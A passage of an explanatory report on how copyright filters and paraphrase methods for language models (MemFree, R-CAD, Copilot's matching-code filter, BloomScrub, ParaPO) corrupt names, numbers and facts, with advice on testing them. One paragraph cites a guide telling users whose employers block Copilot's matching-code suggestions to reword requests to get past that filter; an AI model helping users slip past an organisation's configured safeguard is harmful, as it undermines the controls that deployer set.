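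Researchers usually check all these tools against human readers, who also make mistakes. *Can We Trust the Judges?* cites an earlier benchmark whose builders re-examined 80 cases that their three best metrics had all apparently got wrong. The human label was wrong in 35 of them. Hastuti and colleagues had six people, including medical practitioners, rate watermarked answers. The GPT-4o judge's ratings correlated with the people's ratings at 0.88 for relevance but only 0.61 for factual accuracy, which matters most here.

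### Traps

Comparing constraints at different strengths can reverse their ranking. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, a watermark called KGW had a net decrease of 2.1% at 50% detectability and 22.3% at 98%, while a version of Google's SynthID had a net decrease of 4.8% at 98%. KGW would seem safer if its result at 50% were compared with SynthID's at 98%. The study avoids this by tuning every watermark to the same detectability. Similarly, copying filters need to be compared at the same level of remaining copying, and style rules at the same rate of compliance.

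Short answers may never trigger the constraint. For example, a filter that blocks runs of five words can't block an answer of two or three. Fact-recall questions like those in *COPYBENCH* can therefore show that a model still recalls facts, but not that it can state them in a paragraph under the filter. Short answers also leave no time for prefix drift to build up. When *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* stopped the KGW watermark from acting directly on factual tokens, the remaining errors grew with the length of the answer and made up most of the total after about 70 tokens.

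The way refusals are counted can make the same filter look harmful or harmless. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a filter makes it refuse 100, including 90 that it would have got right, but changes nothing else. Counting refusals as errors gives an accuracy of 81%, a loss of nine points. Leaving them out gives 810 correct answers out of 900, or 90%, which is no loss. Neither figure shows that 100 questions went unanswered and that the filter added no false answers. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* counts an answer that omits a required fact as wrong. This is defensible, but it means that the paper's net decrease combines missing facts with false ones.

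A judge that gives one overall mark may score smooth prose highly even when a date is wrong. Chen and colleagues used a judge called Prometheus 2 to rate fluency, and its fluency ratings agree well with people's. But Gharsallah and colleagues found it the weakest of their six judges at tracking factual errors. Asking for separate marks for fluency and accuracy helps if the accuracy question is broad enough. Hastuti and colleagues asked their judge about inaccurate or unrelated medical terms, which might not cover a changed dose.

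If the runs with and without a constraint use different temperatures, the constraint can appear to lower scores even when it has no effect. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true/false test in which the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly between one third and one across the questions. With ordinary sampling, the model averages 66.7%. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its likelier answer and scores 75%. If the unconstrained run used a temperature of zero and the constrained run used ordinary sampling, the constraint would appear to lower the score by 8.3 points.

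The baseline can also have its own constraint. Both runs in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* used a setting that forbids repeating any three-token sequence. This keeps the comparison fair, but the results might differ in a product without that setting.

### A minimum test for a deployer

A company that wants to know whether a constraint is safe for its own product could run the following test.

1. Fix the constraint's strength, and decide in advance how large a loss would matter. Two points is a reasonable figure for a tool that reports facts.
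2. Collect questions from real use, each with the document that answers it. Include doses, deadlines, negations and conditions, and make sure the answers are long enough for the constraint to act.
3. Generate three answers to each question with the same settings, two without the constraint and one with it.
4. On a smaller set, run the constraint's software with the rule neutralised. Kaplan suggests setting a watermark's bias to zero, and an empty blocklist would do the same job for a filter. Any loss that remains points to a bug.
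5. Match names and numbers exactly, and use entailment in both directions or a judge with the source document for everything else. Have a person read every pair whose mark changed and a sample of the others, without knowing which answer is which.
6. Before trusting the marks, try the method on answers with planted errors and on harmless rewordings. Somebody other than the person who tuned it should write them. Frias found that one attempted repair fell from 75% accuracy to 53% on separately written examples.
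7. Report both flows, the flows between the two unconstrained runs, refusals as a category of their own, and the share of answers in which the constraint acted.

The number of questions depends on how many marks change. Let b be the share of pairs that turn from right to wrong and c the share that turn from wrong to right. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent questions is roughly

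n = 7.84 × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)².

When b is 6% and c is 4%, the loss is two points and n is about 1,950. For the same two-point loss, 780 questions are enough when b is 3% and c is 1%, but about 4,300 are needed when b is 12% and c is 10%. A test with 1,000 questions would miss the loss about half the time in the first case. Without pairing, detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 83% would take about 5,300 questions in each run.

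The deployer can ignore the pairs whose marks stayed the same and test whether right-to-wrong changes outnumber wrong-to-right changes by more than chance would explain. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) used an exact version of McNemar's test, which works this way, to detect an accuracy drop of only 0.79%. Failing to find a loss does not prove that there is none. To conclude that any loss is within the limit chosen beforehand, Kaplan requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within that limit, which takes a similar number of questions here.

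Sampling several answers to each question and averaging the marks reduces the number of questions needed. For a 164-question test, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error at 4 points with pairing alone and at 1 to 2 points with pairing and averaging. But repeated answers to one question aren't independent, and neither are questions about the same leaflet, so the calculation has to treat each leaflet, with all its questions and answers, as a single unit. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

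## Filters that block copied passages

A copying filter that checks each token, as MemFree decoding does, can cause a broken name or a wrong date in the answer. If the filter checks the finished text instead, as GitHub Copilot's does, it can block the whole text and leave the user without an answer.

### How MemFree decoding works

*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduced MemFree, software that first lists every run of n tokens in the protected texts. When n is ten, for example, MemFree checks each token the model picks by looking up the run formed by that token and the nine before it. If the run is on the list, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and checks the next-ranked token. Each candidate needs only one lookup because all the earlier runs have already passed.

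The list can be enormous, so MemFree stores it in a Bloom filter, a compact table for checking whether an item is on a list without storing the item itself. The table is a long row of bits, all zero at first. To add a run of tokens, the software applies k hash functions, formulas that each turn the run into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To look up a run, it computes the same positions. If any of those bits is zero, the run isn't on the list. If all of them are one, the run is probably on the list, but other runs may have set the same bits by coincidence. The filter therefore catches every listed run, but sometimes also blocks one that isn't on the list.

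For N runs and a false positive rate f, the row needs

m = −N ln f / (ln 2)²

bits, and the best number of hash functions is about (m/N) ln 2. Ippolito and colleagues accepted a false positive rate of 1%, which takes about 9.6 bits per run and seven hash functions. Their filter covered the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and took up only 1.6 gigabytes because it left out runs that occurred fewer than ten times. Listing every run would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

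With a false positive rate of 1%, the software would block about two tokens by accident in a 200-token answer, because it looks up at least one run for every token. Only 13% of such answers would have no accidental blocks. Lowering the rate to one in a million triples the memory needed, but the total is still small when the list covers a few thousand articles.

The filter stops almost all exact copying. Ippolito and colleagues gave GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of each of 30,000 passages from the Pile. It continued more than 12,000 of them word for word without the filter and four with it. Those four were too rare in the Pile to be on the filter's list.

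A blocked token doesn't stop a recitation for long. After the model writes a substitute, it can return to the original wording for the next n − 1 tokens, because any run of n tokens ending there still includes the substitute. The filter then blocks the nth token, which would complete n copied tokens in a row. A model that keeps returning to the passage therefore has to change about one token in n, which is 10% of them when n is ten and 17% when n is six. This fits the experiment with GPT-Neo, in which most 50-token continuations needed fewer than five changes.

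The positions where a filter forces changes don't depend on what the tokens mean. If one token in five carries a fact, a filter that blocks copied runs of six tokens would force about 20 changes in a 120-token recitation, and about four of those would fall on tokens that carry facts.

### Checking the finished answer

The alternative is to let the model finish, compare the whole answer with the list, and reject it if it matches. Ippolito and colleagues call this retroactive censoring. Running the model again until an answer passes is called rejection sampling, and it doesn't force any substitutions. But a model that has memorised a passage will often produce it again. If it reproduces the passage in 95% of attempts, the software needs 20 attempts on average, and with greedy decoding every attempt gives the same answer.

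Retrying can also favour flawed copies, since an attempt with one wrong word may pass the filter when an exact copy would be blocked. Ippolito and colleagues found that Copilot, with its filter on, continued the standard notice of a free-software licence with the misspelling "redistribut" and with "as" and "or" in capitals. GitHub had not published the details of its filter, so we can't tell whether these errors appeared because of the filter or the model would have made them anyway.

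GitHub has studied this kind of copying since Copilot's launch. An automatic search found no significant overlap with the training code for most suggestions, but flagged 473 cases for a closer look (GitHub, 2021). In June 2022, GitHub introduced an optional blocking filter. A few months later, it acknowledged in *Preview* (2022) that blocking "doesn't address all use cases" and promised to show developers where similar code appears and under which licence. It then released a test version of this feature, which displays each match in the editor, along with every repository that contains it (GitHub, 2023). Developers could choose between this and blocking.

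Showing the source gives the developer the code unchanged and lets them decide whether its licence allows the intended use. Blocking is cruder because, according to GitHub, a response that fails the filter is "either truncated or discarded entirely". GitHub's instructions for finding matching code indicate that some Copilot products don't offer blocking and show references instead.

### Steering away from a protected text

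Reversed context-aware decoding, or R-CAD, has no list of forbidden sequences. Wei and colleagues adapted it from a method that makes a model rely more heavily on a document in order to reduce hallucination. R-CAD does the opposite with a protected document. When a user's request x closely resembles a blocklisted text, the software retrieves that text, c, and runs the model twice at each step, once with x and once with c in its place. Both runs also see the answer so far. The software then draws the next token y from

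softmax[(1 + α) logit(y | x) − α logit(y | c)].

Logits are the model's raw scores, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Written with probabilities, the formula gives each token a weight proportional to

p(y | x) × [p(y | x) / p(y | c)]^α.

A token therefore loses probability if the protected text makes it much more likely. But a text also makes its own facts more likely. In the pharmacy example, the model gave "weekly" a probability of 0.90, "a" 0.06 and "daily" 0.04. Suppose that these become 0.99, 0.006 and 0.004 when the model is given the leaflet. Because the leaflet supports "weekly", the correct dose, the word's probability falls to less than 1% with α at 3, the setting that Wei and colleagues used. Banning the word would have almost the same result.

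Wei and colleagues tested R-CAD on a version of Llama 2 7B that they had trained on news articles. R-CAD changes decoding only when a request is close enough to a blocklisted text. The model's F1 score on questions about the articles was 40.5 out of 100 both with and without R-CAD. But when the researchers simulated the worst case by supplying R-CAD with the right article for every question, the score fell to 5.7. Even with α at 1, it was only 14.9. In a real product, the loss would depend on how often the retrieval step finds a match. R-CAD also roughly halves the model's speed because it needs a second run of the model.

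### What CoTaEval measured

These tests were part of CoTaEval, the first benchmark of the side effects of copyright takedown methods. Its blocklist for news contains 1,000 CNN articles. Wei and colleagues asked 500 questions about blocklisted articles and 500 about other CNN articles. In one setting, the prompt included the article, much as a search chatbot would supply it. In the other, the model was trained on the articles and answered without them in the prompt. MemFree blocked runs of six tokens, which is roughly four or five English words.

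| Model and setting | Blocklisted articles: F1 without filter | With MemFree | Other articles: F1 without filter | With MemFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, article in prompt | 53.9 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 53.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, article in prompt | 59.5 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, article in prompt | 62.9 | 55.9 | 64.5 | 61.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, from memory | 40.5 | 36.2 | 40.6 | 37.9 |

With the article in the prompt, MemFree lowered scores by 6.6 to 8.1 points on blocklisted articles. It lowered scores on other articles by 1.9 to 2.7 points. Any one of these four smaller differences could be due to chance, because every score has a margin of error of 1.5 to 3 points, but all four are drops. News articles share names and stock phrases, so a blocklist built from one set of articles will catch some wording in another.

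The loss of 6.6 points is some mixture of wrong answers and right answers with misspellings, and the table doesn't show how many answers became false. F1 gives no credit for a misspelled word, so "Adenhrt" for the baseball player Nick Adenhart counts against the filter as much as somebody else's name would.

The benchmark's other tests showed little damage, but most of them could hardly have detected any. MemFree did not change scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, where each answer is a single letter and so too short to contain a run of six tokens. On MT-Bench, where a model judge marks open-ended answers out of ten, Llama 2 7B's score stayed at 6.3 and the 70B model's fell from 7.1 to 6.6 with the news blocklist, which is within the margin of error. Summaries of blocklisted book chapters also scored only slightly lower, but Wei and colleagues scored them by word overlap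 with a reference summary.

Banning only longer runs of tokens hurt accuracy less but let more copying through. For Llama 2 7B with the article in the prompt, increasing the banned length from six tokens to 12 raised F1 on blocklisted articles from 47.3 to 53.5. At 24 tokens, F1 was 53.9, the same as without a filter. Wei and colleagues measured copying with a win rate, the chance that a method's output resembles the protected text less than the output of another randomly chosen method. The win rate was 63.0% at six tokens, 48.4% at 12, 43.0% at 24 and 24.2% without a filter. Blocking 12 tokens instead of six therefore restored nearly all the lost accuracy and kept about 60% of the improvement in win rate, so a deployer worried about long passages has little reason to block six.

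MemFree also reduced performance much less than some of the alternatives. Adding random noise to the scores of the likeliest tokens cut Llama 2 7B's F1 on blocklisted articles from 53.9 to 19.1. Four unlearning methods reduced the score of the model trained on the articles from 40.5 to between 16.9 and 28.3. A system prompt that forbade copyright violations caused no measurable loss when the article was in the prompt. Its win rate was higher than MemFree's for the 7B model (59.1% to 45.7%) but lower for the 70B model (28.4% to 62.8%), so a prompt that works on one model may not work on another.

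### Broken words and wrong numbers

One of CoTaEval's sample outputs comes from an article about a tropical storm near Belize. Without a filter, Llama 2 7B copied the figures correctly. With the MemFree filter, it wrote "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season" instead of 2008, along with "issed", "saide" and "huricanes". Wei and colleagues point out the wrong year, but the output also contains three errors that are much harder to notice. It forecasts 15 inches of rain for Belize instead of 10 and 15 named storms instead of 16, and it refers to Category 2 hurricanes instead of Category 3.

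Readers can at least tell from the misspellings that something has gone wrong. If a company ran a spellchecker over this text, the forecast would still be false, but readers would have no misspellings to alert them.

When the filter blocks a token, it can cause spelling errors. A token usually includes the space before a word, and the model's next choice is often the same word without the space, or a fragment of the word, either of which breaks the match. For example, "15 inches" becomes "15inches". If the blocked token is part of a number, the model may choose a different digit.

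Filters are especially likely to block numbers in Llama 2, which splits them into single digits. In one MT-Bench question, a company invested $8,000 in one year and half as much in the next, and the model had to give the total. The unfiltered model answered $12,000. With a filter built from news articles, it answered "$12,00", and a later total of $14,000 became "$14,00". The digits and comma in "12,000" make exactly six tokens, so a single article containing that number puts it on the filter's list. This is probably why both totals lost their last zero. The judge lowered the answer's score from 10 to 9.

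Filters can also block long names. Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers of several standard tests against their filter of ten-token runs from the Pile. In three question-answering tests, fewer than one in ten answers were longer than ten tokens, but 6% to 11% of the ten-token runs in those long answers were in the filter, compared with the 1% expected by chance. When a short question has a long answer, the answer is often a name or title with only one correct form, such as the Academia de Bellas Artes de San Fernando. Another match was "Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktou", which stops partway through the surname, so a model that had written the earlier part of the name would have to finish it wrongly.

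Filters that count tokens also block more text in some languages than in others. GPT-Neo's vocabulary was designed for English and splits words in other languages into many more pieces, so ten tokens may cover only two or three words. Ippolito and colleagues list "für verfassungswidrig", part of the usual German wording for declaring a law unconstitutional, among the matches. In one test available in both languages, the filter contained 4.7% of the ten-token runs in the English references and 42.9% of those in the Russian ones. These figures describe a worst case, in which the model would produce exactly the reference answer without the filter. Even so, a company that serves several languages would do better to set the length of its banned runs in words or characters.

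### What the filter leaves alone

Near-copies still get through exact-match filters, and so do copied plots and characters. Chen and colleagues asked models to continue passages from novels and, separately, to write original stories from openings based on events in novels. For Llama 3 70B, the MemFree filter cut near-exact continuations from 10.5% to 0.6%. But 6.9% of stories repeated more than five of a novel's events without the filter and 7.2% did with it, and about 15.5% reused several of its characters either way.

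The model told much the same story when it could no longer use the novel's sentences. This is mildly encouraging for fidelity, though a novelist would see it as a failure. The fluency ratings didn't change either.

The best evidence that most users never encounter a blocklist comes from *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026), a paper mainly about decoders that stay close to a model trained without the protected works. For comparison, Vijayavallabh ran MemFree on 850 ordinary prompts. The filter wasn't triggered by any of them, and a model judge found no loss in quality. A model that had memorised passages from novels reproduced 42% of their words in nearly verbatim stretches of at least 20 words. With the protected works on its blocklist, MemFree cut this to 2%.

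Zero cases in 850 means that the true rate is probably below 0.35%, at least for similar prompts and a similar list. The result doesn't carry over to every filter. A filter that blocked six-token runs from news articles spoiled a simple sum about a company's spending. A Bloom filter with a false positive rate of 1% would accidentally interfere with about 40% of answers only 50 tokens long, so Vijayavallabh's blocklist must have had a much lower rate or no false positives.

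Copilot, a working product, provides a rough check. Its list is far larger because it covers all public code on GitHub, but according to GitHub's documentation, matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

The low rate on ordinary prompts and the losses in CoTaEval are compatible, because the losses occur on requests close to the listed works. Suppose 1% of the questions people ask a chatbot concern blocklisted articles, and the filter lowers accuracy on those questions by eight points. The average loss over all questions is 0.08 points, which no test of reasonable size would detect, but people asking about those articles would get noticeably worse answers. A deployer therefore needs to test the filter on questions about the listed works as well as on general traffic.

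### Law, code and quotations

Many of the texts that models reproduce most readily are ones that anyone may copy. Ippolito and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 the first 100 words of various documents. The model continued 30 of 42 open-source licences almost word for word, but only 7 of 77 novels. Licences appear in many software projects, so they recur often in training data. A blocklist made from frequently repeated training text, like the one for the Pile, will include the same documents. A filter using that list can't distinguish a leaked address from an accurate quotation of a president's speech.

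A filter that blocks copied passages can badly distort the meaning of a legal text. Pennsylvania law lists the grounds on which a court may terminate a parent's rights. In an example that Ippolito and colleagues list under the heading "Synonyms", GPT-Neo had reached "The rights of a parent in regard to a child" in this statute when the filter rejected the next word, "may". The model wrote "are not terminated" instead, which turns a power of the court into a protection for the parent.

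Ippolito and colleagues found that 88.6% of the reference summaries in a collection of US bills contained at least one run that matched the filter, as did 86.8% of summaries of scientific papers. These shares are high partly because a long summary contains so many runs that an accidental match is almost inevitable. Only 3.0% of the runs in the bill summaries and 1.4% of those in the paper summaries matched, and accidents alone would give 1%. Genuine matches were therefore about 2% of runs in the bill summaries and well under 1% in the paper summaries. Those in the bill summaries included the names of statutes, such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which a summary can't reword. The researchers suggest leaving legal documents and Wikipedia off the filter's list.

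Program code has even less room for substitutes. In one of their examples, GPT-Neo was writing an Android app when the filter blocked the end of "startActivity", a command that opens a new screen. The model wrote "startActivities" instead, a different command that needs a different kind of input. The filter then blocked the end of "finish", and the model wrote "finishing", which isn't a command in Android. The code can't run with these wrong endings, though a person could still understand an essay with similar mistakes.

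A filter that discards whole suggestions avoids such errors, but it can withhold code that nobody would regard as copied, though the evidence for this is thin. *Disabled “Suggestions Matching Public Code”*, a guide by samqbush, is for people whose employers have set Copilot to block matching code. It advises them to reword requests such as "Generate a pom.xml for this workspace" and a question about the quality of the user's own file. A pom.xml file describes the parts of a Java project, and much of it is the same in every project. The guide suggests that the filter sometimes blocks routine work, but one user's advice can't show how often.

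Quotations are the hardest case, since they are accurate only if they repeat the source word for word. Under a six-token filter, a model can't quote more than five consecutive tokens of a listed article, even when the quotation would be lawful. If it tries, it may put altered words inside quotation marks and attribute them to a real person. CoTaEval and CopyBench don't measure this, because neither asks for quotations.

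Scripture and other public-domain texts can end up on a filter's list even if the company lists only protected works. If a protected novel quotes a psalm from the King James Bible, the psalm's wording goes on the list with the rest of the novel. A user who then asks for the psalm could get a corrupted verse. To prevent this, the company can remove from the list any run of words that also occurs in a collection of freely usable texts before it builds the filter.

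When a user wants protected text verbatim, refusing and linking to the source is more faithful than anything a token filter can produce. If the user only wants the content, the model can paraphrase the whole passage instead of replacing individual tokens. BloomScrub does this by rewriting passages that a filter has flagged, and ParaPO does it by training a model to prefer paraphrases.

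## Requirements to paraphrase

Paraphrasing a whole passage should do less damage than blocking single tokens, but only if the writer knows which words must not change. The clearest failures are in scientific papers, some published long before chatbots existed.

### Tortured phrases

Some authors ran copied passages through software that swaps words for synonyms to get past plagiarism checkers, which look for text that matches published work. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) gave the results their name. Its examples include "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise", "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence" and "motor vitality" for "kinetic energy".

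Such phrases usually arise when the software replaces a fixed term one word at a time. "Signal to noise" is a ratio that engineers use to compare a signal with the interference around it. Replacing each word with a near-synonym produces "flag to clamor", which no longer refers to that ratio. The software can also pick the wrong sense of a word. A random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, becomes an "arbitrary timberland". In an example from *Year after year* (2024), glucose intolerance becomes "glucose bigotry".

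Even a correct synonym can damage a term. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) found papers that had changed "telephone" to "phone" in "computer-assisted telephone interviewing". The meaning is the same, but the abbreviation CATI no longer matches the phrase.

Many of these papers come from paper mills, companies that sell fake research. According to *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), the mills copy existing papers and use a paraphrasing tool to hide the copying. Cabanac and colleagues suspected that advanced language models produced the gibberish, but they also found free websites that rewrote text into the same kind of gibberish. The practice is older than ChatGPT. *Year after year* reports 3,848 conference papers published between 2008 and 2023 with at least five tortured phrases each.

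Cabanac and colleagues found their first examples by chance and used them to find more. They now run the Problematic Paper Screener, a website that searches about 130 million papers every week, according to The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025). It can search for words that occur close together, so it also catches variants with an extra word in the middle (Problematic Paper Screener, *Frequently Asked Questions*). People then check the matches, because a phrase like "enormous information" is sometimes legitimate.

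The number of papers found has grown with the list of phrases. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (2022) reported 1,694 papers found using 276 phrases. The totals reached about 4,000 phrases and more than 12,000 papers by January 2024, and 6,545 phrases and 18,582 papers by February 2025. The list has since passed 7,000 phrases, as Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues report in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*. Publishers are still dealing with these papers. IOP Publishing has retracted nearly 100 from its conference proceedings, according to Retraction Watch's *'Cerebral torment'* (2026). One of them used "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" for smart grids and smart homes.

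These figures don't show how fast the practice is spreading, because adding phrases to the list also turns up older papers. The 18,582 papers are about one in 7,000 of those in the database, and they include only papers with phrases that somebody found absurd enough to list. A search for odd phrases wouldn't detect a paraphrasing tool's change from "may" to "must".

### Rewriting until the copying is gone

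Language models can rephrase a whole sentence and leave a technical term alone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, used this ability in a system called BloomScrub, which works as a loop:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. A Bloom filter, the same kind of compact lookup table that MemFree uses, checks every run of 25 characters against the protected texts. The software joins overlapping matches, so 26 matches in a row, each starting one character later, count as one copied run of 50 characters.
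3. If the longest copied run is below a set limit, the user receives the answer.
4. Otherwise, a second model receives the answer with an instruction to paraphrase it, preserve its meaning and completely rewrite the longest copied run. The software then returns to step 2.
5. If copying remains after a maximum number of rewrites, set at five in the experiments, the system can refuse to answer.

With step 5 switched on, the system guarantees that no copied run above the limit reaches the user. But no step in the loop compares the meaning of the rewritten answer with the first draft or a source.

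Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 28,000 *New York Times* articles, a collection called NewsSpan, and separately on 10,000 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, called NewsQA. They gave the model the first 200 tokens of an article and let it continue. The ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B did the rewriting, with a limit of 50 characters. A larger Llama model then compared each continuation with the real article and rated it from 1 to 5, with higher ratings meaning more faithful or freer of invented details. The researchers also asked factual questions about the articles and scored the answers by word overlap (F1). These are the NewsQA results:

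| Method | Answers with over 50 copied characters | Faithfulness | Freedom from invention | F1 on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 58.3% | 2.8 | 2.9 | 27.7 |
| Prompt against copying | 57.2% | 2.6 | 2.7 | 27.4 |
| MemFree | 24.1% | 2.7 | 2.8 | 25.8 |
| R-CAD | 43.6% | 2.4 | 2.2 | 27.7 |
| BloomScrub | 5.6% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 27.7 |

BloomScrub was by far the best at removing copied text. It cut the share of answers containing a copied run of more than 100 characters from 22.7% to 0.1%, while MemFree cut it to 2.9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that every method except R-CAD preserved the quality of the information. The NewsQA ratings seem to conflict with that conclusion, since BloomScrub lost 0.3 points for faithfulness and 0.4 points for avoiding invented content, and MemFree lost 0.1 points on each.

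The averages also understate the effect on the answers that BloomScrub rewrote. The model always chose its most probable token, so answers that didn't trigger the loop stayed the same. If the loop rewrote about 58% of answers, the share that contained a long copied run, those answers lost roughly half a point on faithfulness and 0.7 points on freedom from invention.

Faithfulness fell less on NewsSpan, from 2.2 to 2.1 with BloomScrub and to 2.0 with MemFree. The order of the two methods reversed, but a difference of a tenth of a point between rounded averages is too small to show which is more faithful.

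Part of the fall may also come from how the judge rated the answers. If a model recites an article, its continuation matches the real one word for word, so any judge should rate it as faithful. A good paraphrase keeps the facts but changes the wording, and a judge that is sensitive to wording may rate it lower. On NewsQA, the methods whose output least resembled the protected text, R-CAD and BloomScrub, also had the lowest faithfulness ratings. Without testing the judge on paraphrases known to keep the facts, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from missing facts and how much from different wording.

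### Why the question scores did not fall

BloomScrub left the F1 score at 27.7 on NewsQA and lowered it only from 47.9 to 47.8 on NewsSpan. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method preserves factual knowledge. But the questions had very short answers, and BloomScrub changes nothing until it finds 50 copied characters.

For NewsSpan, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions with answers of at most two or three words. The longest answer in the five examples they print, "Maryland's highest court", has 24 characters. That is one character too short for the Bloom filter to detect and less than half the limit, so a model that gave only the expected answer to any of these five questions could not have triggered a rewrite.

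The model may have given longer answers than the questions required. MemFree, which blocks runs of six tokens, lowered F1 by 1.9 points on NewsQA and 2.9 points on NewsSpan, so some answers must have been long enough to trigger it. But six tokens are only about 25 characters, so an answer that triggers MemFree can still be far below BloomScrub's limit. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of these answers the loop rewrote, but it was probably very few, since the scores are nearly identical.

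The results for R-CAD, which steers the model away from a retrieved protected text, also show that the question test can't establish whether BloomScrub's paragraphs are accurate. R-CAD left F1 unchanged to within a tenth of a point on both sets of articles, but it had the lowest or joint-lowest ratings for faithfulness and invention on both. It also produced broken text such as "Maximum sustained windsstrengthened some during the day".

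### Two rewrites of one paragraph

Zhang and colleagues print one answer that went through the loop twice. It is about Ali Hassan al-Majid, the Iraqi official known as Chemical Ali, and starts mid-sentence with the words "chemical nickname". The first rewrite turned this into "The notorious chemical nickname was a key figure", which treats the nickname as a person. The second rewrite fixed the grammar by calling him a "chemical engineer", but it also removed his name.

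The draft stated that his execution "had been delayed for political rather than legal reasons". The first rewrite broke off in that sentence at "reportedly due to", and the second completed it with "the complexity of the trials and the need for thorough investigations". The paragraph now attributes the delay to legal reasons, contradicting the draft.

The second rewrite also had to replace a copied phrase about a poison gas attack. It dropped the whole sentence containing the phrase, along with its mention of four death sentences and roughly 5,000 people killed. This satisfied the filter because the copied phrase was gone.

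These errors accumulated because each rewrite started from the previous one. The second model call didn't receive the words "political rather than legal", so it filled the gap with something plausible. If each rewrite had a 3% chance of damaging any particular fact, a paragraph with 20 facts would have a 54% chance of staying intact after one rewrite, 30% after two and 5% after five. The 3% is invented, and real errors aren't independent, but even a low error rate matters when the software rewrites the text repeatedly.

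One example can't show how often this happens. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably not confuse a nickname with an engineer. But it could still delete a difficult sentence, and the loop would accept the result.

### Long names and refusals

Some copied text has no acceptable paraphrase. The name "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" has 62 characters, so it exceeds a 50-character limit. BloomScrub often keeps such names because it only instructs a model to rewrite the copied text, whereas MemFree prevents the model from writing any listed sequence. On NewsQA, 43.3% of the long copied runs that remained after BloomScrub contained a long name, compared with 10.5% of those in the unconstrained answers.

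Switching on refusals removes this flexibility, because an answer that needs the church's full name would exceed the limit after every rewrite and the user would get "Sorry, I am unable to respond". The copied runs left in the experiment include a list of three folk-song titles and the full name of a US government department. A company could exempt names from the limit, but it would have to decide which strings count as names.

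On NewsSpan, refusals lowered BloomScrub's average ratings for relevance from 2.9 to 2.6 and for faithfulness from 2.1 to 2.0, but raised its average for freedom from invention from 2.1 to 2.4. About 11% of BloomScrub's answers still had a copied run of more than 50 characters. If the judge gave refusals of those answers a 1 for relevance and faithfulness and a 5 for freedom from invention, the averages would change by almost exactly the reported amounts. So the remaining answers probably didn't become more accurate.

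### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

BloomScrub leaves the original model unchanged. ParaPO, short for Paraphrase Preference Optimization, trains the model itself to copy less. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, started with a million web documents and selected the 16,000 passages that the model could continue most nearly word for word. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrased each one. The training then taught the smaller model to prefer the paraphrase, y, to the memorised passage, x, by minimising

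ℓ = −log σ(β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β log[π(x)/π₀(x)]).

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives to a passage, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. At the start, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training raises the log probability of the paraphrase by 5 and lowers that of the memorised passage by 15, the expression in brackets becomes 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the loss falls to 0.13.

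The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. It would also be 0.13 if the log probability of the paraphrase stayed the same and that of the memorised passage fell by 20. ParaPO can therefore lower the loss by making recitation less likely, without making accurate paraphrases more likely.

The formula also treats every paraphrase as correct, though some in the training examples had already lost meaning. In one example, the original text is that a problem "will put people off this product" unless it is fixed automatically, and the preferred version weakens this to "may deter people from using this product". In another, the preferred version drops "global" from a description of a medical centre "at a global crossroads" of teaching and patient care. These are small changes in unimportant text, but ParaPO rewards the model for preferring them.

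On Llama 3.1 8B, ParaPO cut the share of book passages that the model continued nearly verbatim from 15.6% to 1.6%, and the share of web passages from 33.4% to 21.6%. Unlearning the books removed almost all copying from books but reduced the share for web passages only to about 28%. ParaPO reduced both because the model learned to avoid memorised text in general. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on random passages instead of memorised ones, it still copied 12.6% of the book passages.

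The effect on other abilities depended on the model. Llama lost 2.8 points on the general knowledge test MMLU, 4.5 on school mathematics and 3.5 on a reasoning test. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 1.1 points on MMLU but gained 3.0 on mathematics and 1.2 on reasoning. Chance could easily explain the mathematics changes, because those scores all fall on whole or half points, which suggests that the test had only 200 problems. None of these tests measures whether the model reports a passage accurately in its own words, as a paraphrase requirement demands.

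ParaPO also seems to change the later part of a recitation more than its beginning. In Llama's stories, the share of 11-word runs that also occur in a large collection of web text and books fell from 17.3% to 14.0%, but the share of five-word runs barely changed, from 99.0% to 98.4%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns to stop reciting a memorised passage after producing a long stretch of it. If so, a ParaPO model may still have to finish a sentence it began from memory, though it can use any ending.

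### Keeping famous quotations

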